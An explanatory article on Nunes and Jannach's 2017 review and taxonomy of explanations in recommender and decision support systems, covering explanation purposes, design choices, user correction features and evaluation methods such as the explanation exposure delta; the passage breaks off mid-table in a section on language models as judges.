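# Nunes and Jannach on explanations in recommender and decision support systems

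## The review and the purposes it found

Software now advises people on many decisions, from which film to watch to which antibiotic to prescribe. In research on such software, an explanation is anything a program shows about a particular piece of advice beyond the advice itself, such as a sentence giving a reason, a chart of other customers' ratings, or a list of the rules the program applied. Researchers have built these explanations since the 1970s, first for medical programs and later for online shops and film sites. In *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations*, Nunes and Jannach (2017) reviewed 217 papers from this research and organized the choices involved in designing an explanation into a taxonomy.

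Ingrid Nunes was then a senior lecturer at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul in Brazil, spending a sabbatical year at TU Dortmund in Germany. She moved to industry in 2022. Dietmar Jannach, the lead author of a textbook on recommender systems, was a professor at Dortmund until 2017 and has since worked at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria.

### Four kinds of advice-giving system

The review uses "advice-giving system" as a collective name for four classes of software. An expert system reproduces a specialist's judgement in a narrow field, like the one in the review that advises rice and wheat growers on crop pests. A knowledge-based system works from a store of facts and rules about its subject, like the program in the review that helps to diagnose reading and spelling problems. A decision support system supplies analysis and leaves the choice to a person, such as a doctor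 who treats sleep disorders. A recommender system picks the few items a particular person may want from a large catalogue, like the products marked "Recommended for you" in an online shop. The classes overlap. The sleep-disorder program's own title places it in two of them, and Nunes and Jannach treated the class names as synonyms when they searched for papers.

A system's decision inference method, the procedure it uses to arrive at its advice, matters more for explanations than the system's label. Two such methods recur in this literature.

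Rule-based inference uses statements of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". For example, a program that diagnoses car faults might have one rule that if the engine does not turn over and the headlights are dim, the battery is flat, and another that if the battery is flat, the driver should recharge it. The program chains the two rules together, and asks about the headlights only because the first rule depends on the answer. A record of the rules it used is therefore most of an explanation.

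MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford began in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections, is the classic case. Its first explanation feature was a debugging aid, according to Buchanan and Shortliffe's *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* (1984). Shortliffe had added a command, RULE, that displayed the rule MYCIN was considering in the programming language LISP. The team then realised that the same rule in English would tell a physician why the program was asking a question. Randall Davis later replaced RULE with two commands, WHY and HOW. Typing WHY repeatedly took the user up the chain of reasoning from the current question to the program's overall goal, while HOW led down the branches to the grounds for a conclusion. In the car example, answering the headlight question with WHY would bring up the battery rule, and a second WHY would bring up the recharging rule above it.

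By studying MYCIN's poor answers, its team found that a trace of this sort shows which rule applied but not why the rule is true. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* attributes this gap to the rules themselves, which are rules of thumb that only a deeper model of the disease could support. Unlike a student, an experienced doctor can supply the missing reasons from memory.

Collaborative filtering needs no rules about its subject at all. It uses the recorded ratings or purchases of many people, and in its older, nearest-neighbour form it finds the users whose past ratings most resemble those of the person it serves. Suppose three such neighbours, with similarity scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, gave a film 5, 4 and 2 stars. The predicted rating is their average weighted by similarity:

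(0.9 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 + 0.3 × 2) / (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3) = 4.15 stars.

This is still easy to explain, since the system can show the neighbours' ratings. Matrix factorisation, a later form, is harder to explain. It learns a list of numbers for every user and another for every item. Multiplying a user's list by an item's list entry by entry and adding up the products gives roughly the rating on record. Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes (2019) point out in *Explanations and User Control in Recommender Systems* that nobody has assigned these numbers a meaning, and that the same holds for the weights in a deep neural network. Neither method has a chain of rules that the system could print as an explanation.

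### From 1,209 papers to 217

In a systematic review, the reviewers fix their questions, search terms and selection criteria before they start reading, so that the choice of papers depends less on their tastes. Nunes and Jannach asked four questions: what explanations contain and how systems present them; how systems generate them; how researchers evaluate them; and what the evaluations and the more theoretical studies conclude.

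Nunes and Jannach searched four databases on 12 August 2016: the ACM Digital Library, IEEE Xplore, ScienceDirect and Springer Link. A paper had to contain "explanation", "justification" or "argumentation" together with a term for decision making or for one of the system classes. They excluded Google Scholar and the preprint server arXiv, partly because they wanted peer-reviewed work. After removing 15 duplicates, they had 1,209 papers. Screening titles and abstracts left 386, and reading the full texts left 302. Most of the remaining exclusions were 57 papers that mentioned a system could explain itself but didn't describe how.

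The 217 papers left are the review's primary studies. Of these, 101 propose a technique for generating explanations, 89 describe a tool that includes them, 22 evaluate or compare explanations, and 5 deal with foundations.

The criteria also narrow the subject. An explanation had to be for the end user, usually the person responsible for the final decision, which ruled out visualisations that help data scientists understand a model. It had to concern the decision at hand, not give general background on a field or instructions for using the interface. There also had to be several alternatives to choose from, so the review excluded simulations and systems that compute the single mathematically optimal solution to a problem. The review is therefore a poor guide to explaining something like an optimised delivery route, even though a driver might want to know the reason for it.

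### The rise and fall of the rule-based system

Nunes and Jannach counted papers and inference methods by decade. In the table below, a paper that combines several methods counts once under each method, and the last period covers only about six and a half years.

| Period | Primary studies | Knowledge-based methods | Rule-based methods among these | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 32 | 33 | 28 | 2 |
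| 1990s | 68 | 50 | 33 | 13 |
| 2000s | 46 | 28 | 11 | 12 |
| 2010 to August 2016 | 71 | 31 | 7 | 24 |
| Total | 217 | 142 | 79 | 51 |

Research on explanations grew with expert systems, shrank when they went out of fashion, and picked up again after 2010. Nunes and Jannach attribute the dip to the declining importance of knowledge-based systems and to the priorities of recommender builders, who had turned to machine learning and cared more about finding the right items than about explaining them. The figures are consistent with this, since the number of rule-based entries and the total number of papers both fell by 22 between the 1990s and the 2000s. But publishing habits may also have played a part. Papers describing a tool dropped from 39 to 18 over the same period, while the number of papers on new techniques hardly changed, and Nunes and Jannach suggest that a working tool was more easily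 accepted as a research contribution in the early days. The later recovery also somewhat overstates the renewed interest in explanations, because computer scientists were publishing more papers on every subject.

The review counts ten entries on explanations for collaborative filtering, all from 2000 onwards. Even after 2010, knowledge-based methods outnumber machine learning, 31 to 24. Anyone who cites the review for what explanations generally look like is therefore largely citing work on programs whose reasoning was readable to begin with.

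### Nine purposes

Nunes and Jannach merged two earlier lists to make their list of purposes. Buchanan and Shortliffe gave five reasons for wanting an expert system to explain its reasoning: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff, writing about recommenders in 2007, named seven aims. Nunes and Jannach put "understanding" under transparency and "acceptance" under trust, which gave them the seven aims plus education and debugging. Tintarev (2023), in an inaugural lecture at Maastricht University, still used the seven aims with practically the same definitions.

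An explanation serves *transparency* when it shows how the system actually reached its advice. MYCIN's WHY command does this, and so does a phone shop's note that its recommender counts a phone as light if it weighs less than 150 grams. Transparency is by far the most common purpose, with 84 of the 190 technique and tool papers. One reason researchers gave for it, in a 1988 paper on probabilistic reasoning, is that the human user "bears the ultimate responsibility for action" and so must be able to account for the decision.

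*Effectiveness*, the second most common purpose with 40 papers, is how well an explanation helps users judge whether the advised option suits them. If a shop points out that a camera has a removable battery and similar models do not, a customer who travels a lot can decide whether that matters. *Persuasiveness* (21 papers) is how far an explanation moves users towards accepting the option, whether or not it suits them. A chart showing that 23 of 33 like-minded viewers gave a film four or five stars may be very persuasive but tell the viewer almost nothing about the film. Because the two purposes can conflict, Tintarev and Masthoff concluded in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* (2012) that evaluators have to state which aim they are testing.

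*Trust*, with 38 papers, means the user's perception that the system is trustworthy, whether or not it deserves that trust. A program might try to build trust by telling users how many of its past suggestions other people accepted. In some of the papers counted under transparency, researchers also hoped for trust as a by-product, so the two figures understate how closely researchers linked the two purposes. Merging trust with "acceptance" also blurs a distinction, because a clerk who doesn't trust a program may still accept its advice if the office requires it.

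*Scrutability* is the user's ability to tell the system that it is wrong and have it corrected. Jannach and colleagues give the example of someone who buys a gift and then gets unwanted suggestions because the recommender counts it among the buyer's own interests. Amazon's "Because you bought" label lets the customer see the mistake and switch off that piece of reasoning. Only seven papers pursued this purpose, which the three authors describe as a major research gap. *Debugging* is the related purpose of exposing defects in the system, as when an engineer reads a displayed rule and notices that a condition is missing.

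The three other purposes concern benefits to the user. *Education* (12 papers) means teaching the user about the subject. For example, a program that advises people with diabetes might explain why exercise changes the dose of insulin they need. Buchanan and Shortliffe had a practical reason to include this purpose, since users who feel that they learn from a system are likely to return to it. *Satisfaction* (15 papers) covers ease of use and enjoyment, which a music service might increase by adding a few lines on a band's history beside a suggested song. *Efficiency* means helping users decide faster, for instance by giving them a two-line comparison of two phones instead of the full specifications. Efficiency and debugging rank lowest.

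The mix of purposes changed over time. Transparency accounted for 15 of the 35 purposes that Nunes and Jannach recorded for papers from the 1980s, and 21 of the 82 for papers after 2010. Persuasiveness became more common. Of its 21 papers, 13 date from 2010 or later, when much of the research had moved to online commerce and sellers' interests had become a factor. Education fell from five papers in the 1980s to one.

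Of the 190 papers, 124 pursue a single purpose, and in 21 the reviewers found no sentence that indicated any. These counts depend on the reviewers' judgment. Nunes and Jannach report that most of the papers do not explicitly state an intended purpose, so they searched the texts for sentences that hinted at one and assigned the labels themselves. The ranking therefore reflects what researchers seem to have wanted, not what their explanations achieved. Because it counts publications, it also cannot show how often commercial systems pursue each purpose. The nine purposes are not all at the same level, so the taxonomy sorts them into three levels of objectives.

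### What the search could miss

A single researcher read each abstract and each paper, and asked a colleague for a second opinion only in borderline cases. This is a common way to save work in a review of this size, but it leaves no rate of agreement between readers. That rate would be most useful for the purposes, because identifying them depends so much on how the reader interprets a sentence.

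The review missed some well-known work because of its choice of databases. Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney's 2005 paper on explaining recommendations, which introduced a test that many of the primary studies use, is missing because it appeared at a workshop. Three more relevant papers, one of them by Nunes, are missing because the digital library of the AAAI, an artificial intelligence society, had search functions too limited for the procedure. Springer Link allowed searches of keywords only, while the other databases allowed searches of abstracts, and it returned 92 papers, compared with 278 to 469 from each of the others. It is unknown how many relevant papers the review missed as a result. Nunes and Jannach believe that few important studies appeared only at workshops, which is plausible, though they offer no count.

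A more serious limit for a reader today is that the search closed in August 2016, years before language models began to write explanations. Text was already the usual form of explanation, but the review's category for it includes fixed templates that a program fills in with feature names. A designer wrote every template and could check it. A language model writes a new sentence each time, and can give a plausible reason for an item that a different algorithm picked on other grounds.

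## Designing an explanation

Designers can use the taxonomy to decide what an explanation should achieve, what it should contain, how and when the system should show it, and how the software should produce it. Nunes and Jannach put the objective first because a team that doesn't choose one may add explanations arbitrarily.

### From the provider's goal to the explanation

The taxonomy has three levels of objectives. *Stakeholder goals* are what the organisation behind the system wants. It may want users to accept the advice, keep using the system, learn about the subject or make better decisions. *User-perceived quality factors* are the impressions that help achieve these goals: confidence in one's decisions, trust, usefulness, ease of use, enjoyment, perceived transparency and scrutability. *Explanation purposes* are what an explanation can contribute directly: effectiveness, efficiency,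 persuasiveness and transparency.

Nunes and Jannach illustrate the levels with a provider who wants lasting relations with customers. This provider needs customers to feel confident about their choices, which requires effective explanations, i.e. ones that help people judge whether an item suits them. A shop that wants to clear old stock would instead start from the goal of acceptance and might aim for persuasive explanations. Its explanation for the same phone could leave out the poor battery.

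The steps from one level to the next are assumptions. People can form intuitive hypotheses about how the objectives affect each other, but Nunes and Jannach admit that researchers still have to study these relationships systematically. Working through the levels makes a team state why it expects an explanation to bring customers back, so that it can check its reasoning.

Tintarev and Masthoff had treated satisfaction as a single aim. Nunes and Jannach split it into ease of use, enjoyment and usefulness, because user studies already measured these separately and because they can conflict. For example, a detailed comparison under every recommended phone may make a shop more useful but harder to use. They also separated perceived transparency from transparency, since users may believe an explanation shows how the system works when it doesn't.

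### What to include

Nunes and Jannach labelled the content of every explanation in the 190 technique and tool papers, then merged labels that expressed the same idea. For instance, they merged "trade-off" into "pros and cons". This left 17 types of information in four groups. Jannach and colleagues give an example sentence for each group from an imagined recommender for mobile phones, although the last is about a camera.

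| Group | Types of information | What the example tells the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences and user inputs | Inputs that decided the advice, preferences the item meets, importance of each feature, predicted rating | The phone fits the customer's stated wish for a light model |
| Inference process | Trace of the rules used, general logic, confidence figure, record of past success | Phones under 150 g count as light |
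| Background and complementary information | Ratings by similar users, similar past cases, relationships between features, outside data, general popularity | The phone is popular with the shop's customers at the moment |
| Alternatives and their features | Decisive features, pros and cons, one option beating another throughout, features that don't matter | The camera's battery is removable, unlike those of similar cameras |

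A single explanation can combine several of these, and the choice depends on the objective. The first sentence helps a customer who never asked for a light phone notice the mistake. The popularity sentence is the same for every customer, so it can't help any of them decide whether the phone is right for them.

Some systems let users ask for the explanation they want. In 37 of the papers, users could ask why the system needed a piece of information, as MYCIN's users could. In 13 they could ask why it had not given some other answer, and in 10 what it would advise if the inputs were different. The last two questions would probably be more useful to a phone buyer, who might well ask a shop assistant "why not the cheaper one?"

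### How to present it

Most explanations in the review cover only the recommended option. A designer can add a baseline for comparison, such as the second-best phone or all the other phones in the same price range. This works only if the explanation is about particular options and not the system's output as a whole. The designer also chooses between a positive perspective, which gives reasons the option suits the user, and a negative one, which gives reasons a drawback is acceptable.

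Text is by far the most common format for explanations, and systems usually produce it from templates or by joining stored fragments. Lists and charts are also fairly common, and one system used speech. Nunes and Jannach found only two proposed forms of explanation that were explicitly based on a preliminary study. They also complain that later comparisons usually changed content, length, wording and format at once, so it is impossible to tell which change caused a difference.

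Ain, Chatti and colleagues (2026), in *Visual or Textual*, tried to isolate the effect of an explanation's format. They used CourseMapper, a learning site that suggests YouTube videos and Wikipedia articles to students who have marked concepts they don't understand. The site scores how similar the key phrases in a video's description are to those concepts. One version explained its suggestions with coloured bands, word clouds and bar charts, and the other gave the same similarity scores in template sentences. All 54 participants tried and rated both versions.

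| Rating | Visual | Textual | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (out of 7) | 5.64 | 5.28 | Yes |
| Satisfaction (out of 5) | 4.21 | 4.01 | Yes |
| Perceived control (out of 5) | 3.98 | 3.85 | No |
| Transparency (out of 5) | 3.94 | 3.85 | No |

When asked directly, 46 participants preferred the visual version. However, it displayed a similarity score beside every video, while readers of the textual version had to press a button to see the score. Some participants liked the visual version because it saved them the clicks, so part of its advantage may come from showing the score automatically rather than from its visual format. Ain and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Szymanski and colleagues in which lay users preferred visual explanations but performed better with textual ones. The new results support using simple charts to satisfy users, but they are not evidence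 that charts lead to better choices.

The study's findings on level of detail are clearer. A "Why" button opened a full list of key phrases, with their similarity to up to five of the student's concepts. Most participants (36) called this unnecessary for deciding whether to watch a video. The same group's earlier system had also explained how the algorithm worked, but the group left that out of CourseMapper because most users had found it too technical or unnecessary.

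A doctor choosing an antibiotic may well want more detail than a student choosing a video. The taxonomy includes the option of offering several levels of detail, and it distinguishes explanations that always appear from those that appear on request or when the situation calls for them. Few of the reviewed systems used these options. Only 16 approaches, about 8%, adapted their explanations to the user's expertise or situation, and only one explained a recommendation to a group deciding together.

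### How the system produces it

A white-box explanation uses information from inside the decision inference method, as MYCIN's rule traces and charts of neighbours' ratings do. For neural networks, some researchers extract rules from the network and build the explanation from those. According to Nunes and Jannach, most of the reviewed papers say little about this step because the explanation followed so closely from the method.

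Explaining a weighted score takes more work, because the program has to decide which features to mention. Suppose a shop scores phones from 0 to 1 on price, lightness and battery. Higher is always better for the buyer, so a cheaper phone has a higher price score. Each feature's weight shows how much a particular customer cares about it. A phone's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by its weight.

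| Feature | Weight | Phone A | Phone B | Weighted difference, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.05 |
| Lightness | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | +0.15 |
| Battery | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.06 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.63 | +0.04 |

The shop recommends phone A. Price has the largest weight, but it can't be the reason, since phone B is cheaper. Lightness is decisive because A's advantage of 0.15 there is larger than its two disadvantages combined, which total 0.11. A white-box explanation with pros and cons would therefore be: "We recommend phone A because it is much lighter, even though phone B is cheaper and has a better battery."

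Nunes had already worked out how a program can write such sentences. In *A Study on Justifications for Choices* (2012), Nunes, Miles and colleagues examined how people justify their own decisions and derived patterns from their answers. *Generating Explanations to Justify Choice*, a chapter of Nunes's doctoral thesis, turns these patterns into algorithms that try the simplest pattern first. If one feature alone determined the choice, the program names it. If the rejected option is worse in some respect and better in none, the program says so. It also checks whether the rejected option has a value that the user ruled out. If none of these applies, it looks for a small set of drawbacks that outweigh all the rejected option's advantages. If that fails because every drawback counts, it uses an "even though" sentence.

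Without two psychological corrections that the thesis adds to the scores, the method uses the "even though" form to explain why phone B was rejected, because B's only drawback is its weight and there is no smaller set of drawbacks to pick out. It explains the choice of phone A only with "Phone A was chosen because of its lightness", since A is better on no other feature. Both sentences follow from the calculation, but only the first tells the customer about the price and the battery. A white-box explanation can therefore be accurate and still omit what a buyer would want to know. Nunes also ran the method on 113 sets of preferences that people had written, with 144 options to choose from. Naming the decisive features was enough to explain 59% of the chosen options, and 22% needed a trade-off sentence.

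A black-box explanation ignores the inference method. For phone A, it might say "We recommend phone A because it is currently popular in our shop." This may be true, but the calculation did not use sales, and the shop could have given the same explanation for phone B if that also sold well.

Other black-box methods use more carefully chosen reasons. Jannach and colleagues describe systems that search customer reviews for reasons that fit a recommendation, so a shop might add that many buyers praise phone A's screen. Another approach finds patterns in purchases, such as a case that people often buy with a certain phone, and gives the pattern as the reason even though a different algorithm picked the item. Some explanations instead describe the recommender itself. Jugovac and Jannach (2017), in *Interacting with Recommenders*, cite a message telling users that the film site MovieLens had been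 right for them 80% of the time. They note that such messages don't have to be true, yet did surprisingly well in an early test of how persuasive different explanations were.

Only 11 approaches in the review were independent of the inference method. Nunes and Jannach wanted more of them, because designers could reuse them across systems and because many newer inference methods are too complex to explain or confidential. Such approaches are less transparent, however, since the stated reason may be unrelated to the real one.

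### Letting the user correct the system

The two sentences about phone A also differ in what a customer can do with them. Someone who reads that lightness outweighed price may decide that lightness doesn't matter that much. If the shop lets this customer move 0.1 of the weight from lightness to price, phone B wins by 0.66 to 0.64. The sentence about popularity gives the customer nothing to change. Jannach and colleagues argue more generally that explanations that mention the user's inputs and the item's features give users more opportunities to make corrections than a general account of how the system works.

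Only seven of the reviewed papers pursued this kind of scrutability. One way to build it is to make the explanation clickable. Shopr, a mobile shopping recommender, gave reasons such as "because you currently like blue". A user who clicked on "blue" reached a page for choosing other colours, and the system immediately updated its suggestions. In another group of systems, users could change the weight of a rule in the explanation if they disagreed with it.

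Amazon's "Because you bought" label is simpler. Customers can tell the shop not to use the earlier purchase for recommendations, or say that they already own the recommended product or aren't interested in it. Jugovac and Jannach point out that a customer can reject one pair of shoes this way but can't say that they have no interest in shoes in general.

In *User Control in Recommender Systems*, Jannach, Naveed and Jugovac (2017) surveyed people about the Amazon feature. More than 90% of participants knew that they could influence their recommendations, but only about 20% knew of the page with the explanations and corrections, and about 8% had used it. About 75% found the "don't use" option very clear or could guess what it meant, so the wording was not the obstacle. On average, participants considered the feature useful but had little intention of using it.

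A second group of participants explained in their own words why they would not use it. About a third had no interest in recommendations. About a quarter thought it too much effort, and another quarter feared bad consequences, such as irreversible changes to their profile. The remaining reason was privacy, which 19% mentioned. Jannach and colleagues suggest an "undo" function, which would address the fear of permanent changes but would not help those who don't want recommendations. Participants were judging a screenshot, so their stated reasons may not be what stops them while shopping.

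Later research on YouTube suggests that people do use corrections when they know about them and have something to correct. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) surveyed adults in the United States. Only 56% knew of the "Not interested" button, but 83% of those who knew of it and had received unwanted recommendations had used it to try to stop them. The 83% is not directly comparable with Amazon's 8%, which includes people who had never heard of the feature. YouTube's button also appears with the recommendation, while Amazon's corrections were on a separate page.

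The researchers also tested whether the buttons worked. In August 2022 they ran 139 automated accounts. Each watched 40 videos on one topic, such as atheism or right-wing politics, and then tried 40 times to get rid of the topic by a single method. Clicking "Not interested" cut the topic's share of homepage recommendations by an average of 88%. "Don't recommend channel" cut it by 49%, although the surveyed users believed it was the more effective button. In accounts that only refreshed the page, the share rose by 32%. No method significantly affected the recommendations next to a video.

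In October 2026 Facebook began letting users add or remove interests in plain language through a chatbot prompt (Hutchinson, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, 2026). In related research, a language model writes a profile of the user's tastes that the user can read and edit. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) gives the examples of deleting a wrongly inferred dislike and adding an interest in horror films. An edit is of little use if it changes only the profile's text. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a working recommender that carries each stated interest through all the later steps, from collecting and ranking candidate items to showing the user which interest led to which item.

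It is less clear what a system should do when a user's later behaviour conflicts with an instruction. According to Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Facebook combines users' instructions with its existing signals. A person who has asked for fewer videos about an illness may still watch the next one to the end, perhaps out of fear, and the system could treat that as renewed interest. Designers have good reason not to let the instruction lose its effect unnoticed. Jugovac and Jannach describe a 2012 experiment by Hijikata and colleagues in which participants whose feedback was ignored were less satisfied than those who could not give any.

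## Testing an explanation

A designer can follow every step of the taxonomy and still produce an unhelpful explanation, so explanations need testing. Nunes and Jannach found that only 40 of the 190 technique and tool papers in their review included an evaluation of the explanations beyond a made-up example. That is 21.1%, the figure in their table, although their text gives 21.5%.

| Period | Technique papers with an evaluation | Tool papers with an evaluation | Share of both |
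|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 0 of 15 | 0 of 17 | 0% |
| 1990s | 5 of 23 | 3 of 39 | 12.9% |
| 2000s | 11 of 22 | 1 of 18 | 30.0% |
| 2010 to August 2016 | 19 of 41 | 1 of 15 | 35.7% |

Testing became more common, and since 2010 just over a third of the papers have included it. But the rise between the last two periods came from a fall in the share of tool papers, in which researchers hardly ever tested the explanations. Among technique papers, the share with an evaluation fell from 50% to 46%.

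Nunes and Jannach suggest that the field probably expected less evidence from expert systems papers in the 1980s and 1990s. In some later papers, the explanation was a side feature, and the researchers evaluated their recommendation algorithm but not the explanation.

Only about half of the evaluations (52.4%) were user studies, so roughly one paper in nine reported testing its explanations on people. Most of the other evaluations calculated a measure such as coverage, the share of the features a user cares about that the explanation mentions. If a customer cares about price, lightness and battery life, an explanation that says only that the phone is light has a coverage of one third. Coverage is easy to calculate, but it doesn't measure whether the customer understood the explanation or chose a better phone.

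Researchers most often built tools for medicine, but they most often tested explanations for films, music and other media. Choosing a bad film does little harm, so it is doubtful how far these results apply to a doctor choosing a treatment.

### What researchers measured, and on how many people

Most user studies relied on questionnaires. Participants typically rated their agreement with statements such as "The user interface is easy to use." Many questions concerned transparency, trust or satisfaction. None of the user studies focused on scrutability or debugging, so the review has no test results on whether explanations help people correct a system.

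Other measures record what people do. Some researchers counted correct decisions in tasks with a right answer, such as diagnosing a disease from its symptoms. Others timed participants, recorded whether they agreed with the recommendation, counted their clicks on more detailed explanations, or tested what they had learned. One forecasting study counted how many of the system's forecasts people adjusted.

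These measures are more objective than a questionnaire, but they still need interpretation. A participant who decides in five seconds may have found the explanation very clear or may not have read it. A high acceptance rate may reflect persuasiveness rather than effectiveness.

Samples were often small. The 45 user studies that reported a sample size had a median of 54 participants and a range from 7 to 556. Between-subjects studies, in which each group sees a different version, need more people than within-subjects studies, in which everyone sees all the versions. The study with seven participants was between-subjects, so at least one of its groups had no more than three members. Another between-subjects study divided 116 people among eight versions, or about 15 for each. A study with groups this small can easily miss a real difference between two explanations.

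Nunes and Jannach accepted questionnaires as an established instrument but also wanted objective measures, because people may find it hard to say how far a system has persuaded them or how transparent it is. The studies also lacked standard designs, standard questions and a common baseline explanation. If one team compares a chart with a list, another compares a one-sentence explanation with none, and each writes its own questions about trust, nobody can combine the results. Nunes and Jannach therefore asked for shared protocols and named an existing one as an example.

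### The explanation exposure delta

Bilgic and Mooney devised this protocol in the 2005 workshop paper that the review's search missed. It tests how well people can judge an item from the explanation alone. Jannach and colleagues describe how it works for films:

1. Participants rate a number of films, so that the recommender can learn their tastes.
2. The recommender picks films for each participant. The researchers show only the explanation for each film and withhold the film's details.
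3. Participants rate how likely they would be to want to watch each film.
4. The researchers present the same films again in a different order, now with full details and a trailer, and don't mention that they are the same films. Participants rate them again.
5. For each film, the researchers subtract this informed rating from the rating in step 3.

The result is the explanation exposure delta. A positive delta means the explanation oversold the film, and a negative one means it undersold it. An effective explanation should give a delta close to zero. The review's table defines the delta less exactly, as the change in a score from before to after an explanation, which would require a different experiment.

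The average delta can mislead. Suppose a participant rates five films after seeing two explanations, X and Y, and then rates them again with full information.

| Film | Informed rating | Rating from X | Delta for X | Rating from Y | Delta for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | +1 | 5 | +1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 | +1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | +1 | 4 | +1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 4 | +1 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | −1 | 5 | +1 |
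| Mean | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0 | 4.6 | +1 |

X has a perfect mean delta of zero only because its two overestimates cancel its two underestimates. It was right about just one of the five films, and its mean absolute difference, which ignores the plus and minus signs, is 4/5 = 0.8 stars. Y overestimates every film by exactly one star.

Correlation shows what Y does well. It measures how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no linear relationship. For X, the calculation takes each film's distance from the mean in both columns, multiplies the two distances and adds up the products, which gives 1.2. Dividing by the square root of the two columns' summed squared distances (1.2 and 5.2) gives

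1.2 / √(1.2 × 5.2) ≈ 0.48.

For Y the correlation is 1. Someone choosing by Y would pick film 1, 2 or 5, which are the three best, while X would lead them to wrongly prefer film 3 to film 5. But someone who relied on Y and watched every film with at least four stars would watch all five, including the two that deserve only three stars.

The mean absolute difference isn't enough on its own either. A third explanation might say only "We think you will like this" and lead the participant to give every film four stars. Its mean absolute difference would be 0.4, better than X and Y, because most of the recommended films happen to deserve four stars. But it wouldn't help the participant choose between the films, and its correlation couldn't be calculated because the ratings never vary. Researchers who use the delta should report the mean, the absolute difference and the correlation together.

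The protocol also has limits that statistics cannot fix. Participants give the informed rating after watching a trailer, and they might still dislike the film itself. Nunes and Jannach note that the delta can assess only certain aspects of an explanation. It measures effectiveness and the direction of persuasion, but researchers still need a questionnaire to learn whether participants found the system transparent.

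### Ten explanations compared

In 2014 Fatih Gedikli, Dietmar Jannach and Mouzhi Ge used the protocol to compare ten ways of explaining a film recommendation. The 105 participants followed the steps above while the researchers timed how long they took to rate a film from its explanation. At the end, participants filled in a questionnaire about satisfaction and transparency. Jannach and colleagues later presented the experiment as a case study of how to evaluate explanations.

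Some of the ten explanations showed how similar users had rated the film, and others gave its average rating among all users. Two were tag clouds, groups of keywords such as "Harrison Ford", "treasure" and "father-son relationship". One of these was personalised, and also used colours to mark the features the system predicted the user would like or dislike.

Tag clouds were among the most effective explanations. The ratings people gave based on them differed from the informed ratings by close to zero on average, and the two sets of ratings correlated strongly, so the errors were not just cancelling out as they do for X. However, participants took significantly longer to read them. The most persuasive explanation stated how many users had given the film four stars or more, and it led people to strongly overestimate the films.

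The questionnaire results were less clear. The personalised tag cloud came first for perceived transparency, while the version without personal colours was in the lowest group. The personalised cloud also had the highest satisfaction score, but most of its leads over other explanations, including some very simple ones, were not statistically significant. Explanations based on similar users' ratings satisfied people least.

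Gedikli, Jannach and Ge drew four guidelines from this:

- Use information about the item's content to make explanations more effective.
- Use forms that people already know, because they take less effort to understand.
- Make explanations more transparent to increase satisfaction.
- Don't optimise mainly for speed, because people will take time over a good decision.

The first guideline has the best support because it is based on the exposure delta. The third is based on a correlation between two sets of questionnaire answers, and people who enjoyed an explanation may have rated it well on everything. The fourth is plausible for someone choosing a film for the evening, but participants in a laboratory have already set the time aside, and a person scrolling through a streaming service may give up on a tag cloud sooner.

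### Testing since the review

In *Whom do Explanations Serve?*, Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues (2025) surveyed 124 papers from 2017 to 2022 on explanations in recommender systems. The papers contain 158 user studies, more than three times as many as Nunes and Jannach analysed for sample size, even though their review covered over three decades of research. The survey's figures imply an average of roughly 130 participants per study, compared with 102 in the review.

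This is probably an improvement, but the two collections aren't directly comparable. The survey covers only recommenders and includes only papers that tested explanations on users and checked the results for statistical significance, so it can't show what share of new explanations go untested. For explainable AI in general, it cites a review by Nauta and colleagues of papers from 2014 to 2020, only one in five of which evaluated explanations with users.

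Wardatzky and colleagues still found no commonly accepted standards for evaluating explanations, and the studies differed too much for a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments. Researchers did not even agree on what "effectiveness" meant. Some asked participants how effective they found the explanation, and others measured the quality of their decisions. These two measures could give opposite results for the same explanation, because someone who feels well advised may still choose badly.

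Repeating an earlier experiment helps separate real effects from chance results, but only one of the 124 papers did this. Nelekar and colleagues repeated a study of health advice with participants from India. Unlike the original study, theirs found that extraverted people responded differently to the explanations. The two samples also differed in their balance of men and women, so the cause of the new result is unclear.

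The participants were also an unusual group. Most had an academic degree, and the average age was between 20 and 40 in most studies that reported it. Among participants whose location was reported, 3,381 were in the United States and 967 were in Japan, the next largest group. Children, older people and residents of Africa and South America rarely took part. This may distort the results, but too few studies compared groups of users to be certain. A film service with customers all over the world therefore shouldn't assume that they will react like American graduates.

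Wardatzky and colleagues recommend using explanations from earlier papers as baselines, sharing data, and discussing how the field could adopt pre-registration, where researchers publish their plan before collecting results. Using baselines alone would help with the problem that Nunes and Jannach described. If every new study also tested the same plain one-sentence explanation, readers could at least compare how much each new design improved on it.

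### Language models as judges

A language model can write dozens of versions of an explanation in an afternoon, more than a team can test on people. One proposed solution is to have other language models rate the versions first, answering the same questions a human participant would. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) tested how well such ratings match those of people.

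The study used a film recommender that follows paths through a network of facts. For example, it recommends *Dark Water* to a user who has watched *Interstellar* because both are dramas. A language model wrote explanations for 989 recommendations, using 18 prompts. The baseline prompt contained only the path. Others left the path out, or added a list of films the user had seen, a description of the algorithm, the user's level of expertise, or an instruction to make the system more transparent.

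Fourteen language models then rated every explanation from 1 to 5 on six statements, such as "I am satisfied with the explanation." The 216 human participants rated explanations from five of the prompts on the same statements. Each person saw eight explanations, all from the same prompt.

| What the prompt contained besides the film's title | Mean rating by people | Mean rating by models |
|---|---|---|
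| Lay user, transparency goal | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Lay user, films seen, transparency goal | 3.57 | 3.54 |
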